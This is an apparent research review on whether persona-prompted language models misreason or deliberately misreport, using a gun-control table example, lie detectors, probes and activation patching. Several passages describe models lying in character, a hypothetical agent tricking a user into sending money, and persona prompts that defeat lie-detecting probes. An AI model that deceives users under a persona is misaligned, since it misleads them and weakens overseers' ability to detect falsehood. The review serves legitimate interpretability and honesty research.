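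In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as the default assistant, even when the statement suits the role the model is playing, because users see the same false content either way. Shanahan and colleagues concede much of this, noting that a user whom an AI agent had tricked into sending real money would take little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a part.

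This argument from consequences shows that the error matters, but not that it arose in the model's reasoning, because misreading the table and misreporting it can do the same harm. The accountant argument is about reasoning, but it applies only if the persona changed the model's calculation. Both sides therefore need evidence of how the model gets from the table to its answer.

### Assistants as selected characters

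Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to post-trained assistants. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence is that models reuse internal features. For example, a feature that is active when people in the training text are sarcastic also makes the Assistant sarcastic when researchers amplify it.

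If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. A persona's error has the same two possible explanations, and the no-persona baseline can help to separate them. If the model reads the gun table correctly without a persona, ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the Republican persona's mistake.

Even an intended mistake can arise in two ways. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. In their example, developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who truthfully denies knowing about them, whenever the Olympics come up. Similarly, a model could play a Republican who understands the table and misreports it, or one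 who doesn't understand it.

The default character, the Assistant, can also influence text in other voices. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks, a harmless probability problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. It wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning script 1% of the time. Across many such tests, the version without post-training usually gave both results about equal probability. A model told to play a Republican may therefore produce a mixture of the Republican and the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain, and whether the underlying model could have goals of its own.

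### Motivated reasoning as a steered chain of thought

One theory of human behaviour makes playing a partisan more like being one. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model people as if they had a language model in their heads. On this theory, people act by completing patterns, in effect answering what a person like them does in a situation like this. Much of this behaviour is habit absorbed from others, which the researchers call implicit norms.

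The paper illustrates motivated reasoning with an invented train of thought about the gun table, in the version where the data count against the ban. The reader supports gun control and is pleased to see that crime fell in more of the ban cities than it rose in. The reader then calculates the proportions, as one should, and finds that cities without a ban did better. The reader suspects a mistake, objects that the two groups of cities probably differed from the start, and returns to the raw counts. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the raw counts.

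In this example, the reader does the right calculation but still reaches the wrong conclusion, because the norm attached to a political identity steers the later steps. The theory does not include motive as a separate component. If the theory is right about people, a model whose persona steers its reasoning in this way reasons much as a human partisan does. But the train of thought is an illustration rather than data, and later studies give mixed support to the human finding it is meant to explain, that numeracy increases partisan bias.

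Leibo and colleagues expect motivated chains of thought to become more biased as they get longer, so a researcher could compare runs in which the persona answers at once with runs in which it reasons at length. If the partisan errors appear only after long reasoning, steering explains them better than a stock answer does. However, a model deliberately portraying someone who rationalises would produce the same pattern.

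### Asking again in or out of role

The simplest check is to ask the same question without the persona. Von Klinski and colleagues built a collection of 8,916 responses this way. Three open models answered factual questions both as the default assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In every pair, the assistant's answer was right and the character's was wrong. This shows that a model can give a false answer in character to a question it otherwise answers correctly. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers kept only the questions that produced this contrast in all three models.

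If a model reads the gun table correctly out of role, it may have been acting while in role, or the persona may have changed how it compared the figures. Suppose that it reads 90% of tables with unwelcome results correctly with no persona and 54% as a Republican. Under either explanation, accuracy should return to 90% when the persona is removed. A correct answer out of role rules out a lack of ability, as when Gupta and colleagues found that a model missed a question as a disabled person but got it right as an able-bodied one. It doesn't show what the model calculated while in role.

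Repeating a question while the model stays in role can show more about the character it is playing. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that an agent that makes things up will give varied answers when a user regenerates its reply, while one playing an honest but mistaken character will keep giving the same answer. A deceptive character may also give consistent answers, but its lies should depend on what the listener knows. In their example, a dishonest car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

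A researcher could adapt this test by having the Republican persona explain the table once to a newspaper and once, in confidence, to a Republican campaign that needs accurate figures. If the persona reads the table correctly only for the campaign, the character was misreporting it to the newspaper. If the persona makes the same mistake for both, the model is playing someone who misreads the table, although the model could still have worked out the right answer in order to avoid giving it.

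*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested how firmly models defend a persona's views. The researchers presented a claim as the persona's own statement, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The 15 personas included historical figures such as Darwin, and the claims included beliefs of their time that are now known to be false. After training on 300 in-character answers for each persona, Llama 3.3 70B defended these false beliefs only 14% of the time. It defended true claims that were accepted in the persona's day 65% of the time, so it was not giving in to every challenge. It often withdrew a false claim without leaving the role. Lighter methods, including a prompt alone, produced even less commitment, while a more intensive form of character training raised the figure for false beliefs to 62%.

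### Offering a reward for accuracy

Paying people for correct answers narrowed the partisan gap in Khanna and Sood's experiment, but a model has no use for money. Leibo and colleagues treat a stated goal as additional context that makes some continuations more likely. A prompt that promises the persona $10 for a correct answer therefore describes a partisan who is being paid to be accurate. The model may portray such a person as more careful regardless of whether the unpaid persona misread the table or misreported it.

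An instruction addressed to the model rather than the persona, such as a warning that only correct answers count, may lead the model to abandon the role. The test would then be another out-of-role check. Rewarding correct answers during training could also improve accuracy, but it would change the model under study.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning can help show whether it is reasoning wrongly or acting, but it may leave out what caused the answer. Reasoning such as "The ban cities did better, but a Republican would deny it" would be good evidence of acting, while reasoning that mentions only the raw counts would suggest that the model never made the right comparison.

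Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied this in three small models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a line stating that an expert had chosen A. They called the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, and looked at cases in which the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. (The term is generous, since following an expert can be sensible.)

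They then trained probes, small classifiers that make predictions from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could partly predict whether it would switch, scoring from 0.65 to 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the reasoning was complete, the probes did better than GPT-5-nano, a small model given the whole text. A stronger model might narrow that difference.

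In one example with Qwen-3-8B, a probe identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, hardly more often than chance in the middle, and 95% of the time near the end. The probes could also recover the hint when the model had not followed it, so the rise near the end does not show that the model returned to the hint to choose its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use play any causal role.

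A model's reasoning and answer can contradict each other. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, then began its reply by saying this was incorrect. They also say it is unclear whether models treat written reasoning as the character's thoughts or as working that helps produce the character. If the reasoning belongs to the character, a biased chain of thought may be as much a part of the performance as the answer.

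Editing the reasoning is more informative than reading it. A researcher could insert the correct percentages into the Republican persona's reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer becomes correct, the missing comparison mattered. If the persona still gives the partisan answer, the problem lies in a later step, as in the example from Leibo and colleagues.

### Looking for the right answer inside the model

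Probes could also show whether a model represents the right answer while it gives the wrong one. Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on 1,600 true and false statements and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Training Llama to play historical figures raised the score of false beliefs from their time by only 0.05, and prompts also changed it little. More intensive character training raised it by 0.12. By comparison, training the model on harmful medical advice, which worsens its behaviour in many unrelated areas, raised the score of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

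This supports the idea that a persona prompt mostly changes what the model says. But Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that such a probe may track how plausible or likely a statement is, not whether the model treats it as true. The results also concern stored facts. A model can have learned that the Earth orbits the Sun before it plays an ancient astronomer, but it has to work out the answer to a question about a new table. If the persona interferes with that reasoning, the model may contain no right answer for a probe to find.

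Persona studies are also difficult for probes. When von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, a probe based on asking the model "Did you lie?" dropped from a score of 0.90 to 0.33, worse than chance. In another test, where the true answers broke a formatting instruction and the false ones obeyed it, all but one of the existing probes tended to rate the false answers as more truthful, apparently because they had learned to detect obedience. A model given a Republican persona is likewise obeying its prompt when it gives the partisan answer. The researchers' own probe, trained partly on examples in which the model had to give wrong answers, scored 0.98 under the shared persona prompt, so the problem can be reduced.

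### Activation patching

A probe shows that information is present, whereas activation patching tests whether a part of the model affects the answer. The method has four steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the persona, and a question that the model gets right with the first and wrong with the second.
2. Run the first prompt and save the output of every internal component.
3. Run the second prompt, but replace one component's output with the saved version and let the rest of the model continue from there.
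4. Measure how far the right answer recovers, then repeat the process for other components and questions.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, applied this to personas such as "good student", "bad student" and "Asian student", using 14,024 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They worked mainly with a version of Llama 3.2 that has only a billion parameters. Their measure was

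Δ = (change in the correct option's score) − (average change over all four options)

where the scores are the model's raw values before it converts them into probabilities. If patching raises the correct option by 0.5 and the average by 0.2, Δ is 0.3.

The largest effects came from the early layers that process each word separately, especially at the position of the word that named the persona, and from the middle attention layers, which move information between words. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers build a representation of the persona, which the middle layers then use to influence the answer. The importance of the persona word's position is partly a result of the study's design, since that word was usually the only difference between the two prompts.

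The effects on accuracy were tiny. The model scored between 50% and 51% both as a good student and as a bad one. It got 272 questions right only as the good student and 245 right only as the bad one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the average probability it assigned to the correct answer was reliably lower for personas with negative descriptions than for those with positive ones, by about 0.3 percentage points.

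The choice of questions also limits what the patching shows. Poonia and Jain found that replacing some personas' activations with those from a neutral assistant improved the answers, and inferred that those personas had introduced a bias that hampered reasoning. But they patched activations only on questions that the assistant got right and the persona got wrong. For the "White student" persona, there were 300 such questions, compared with 246 that the persona got right and the assistant got wrong. On those 246, the same replacement might well have made the answers worse.

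The models had to choose an option without first writing any reasoning, and none of the personas was partisan. A study of the gun table could patch the Republican persona's activations at different stages to test whether the persona changes the calculation, while the model is comparing the percentages, or only the report, after an intact comparison. But even a changed calculation could come from the model portraying someone who is bad at arithmetic.

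### Distance from the default character

Lu and colleagues measured how far a role takes a model from its default character. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, with five prompts per role, and averaged the internal activations for each role. They subtracted the average across all roles from the average for the default Assistant. The resulting direction, which they call the assistant axis, runs from characters such as ghosts and bards at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other.

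Moving the activations along this axis changed how fully the models took on a role. Qwen 3 32B, prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, normally replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers moved its activations away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In models without post-training, the same axis favoured helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants. This fits the idea that post-training selects a character from those the model has already learned.

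In a persona study, the axis could show whether a Republican prompt makes the model leave its default character, the Assistant, or only adopt some opinions. If partisan errors increased with distance from the Assistant, that would suggest the errors depend on the model playing a character. But distance alone doesn't show which character it is playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon was more willing to help with harmful requests. A Republican who misreads tables in the party's favour could likewise be as far from the Assistant as one who reads them accurately.

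Patching and the axis cannot establish a motive without a test of behaviour. The invented rule about warehouse lighting could provide that test, because errors that come from a motive should favour whichever side the persona's party takes. If the researcher also ruled out an obvious objection to the table, for example by stating that the warehouses were alike before the rule, a persona with a directional goal should look for another way to reach the same conclusion. Patching could then test whether information about the party's position affects the comparison or only the final answer.
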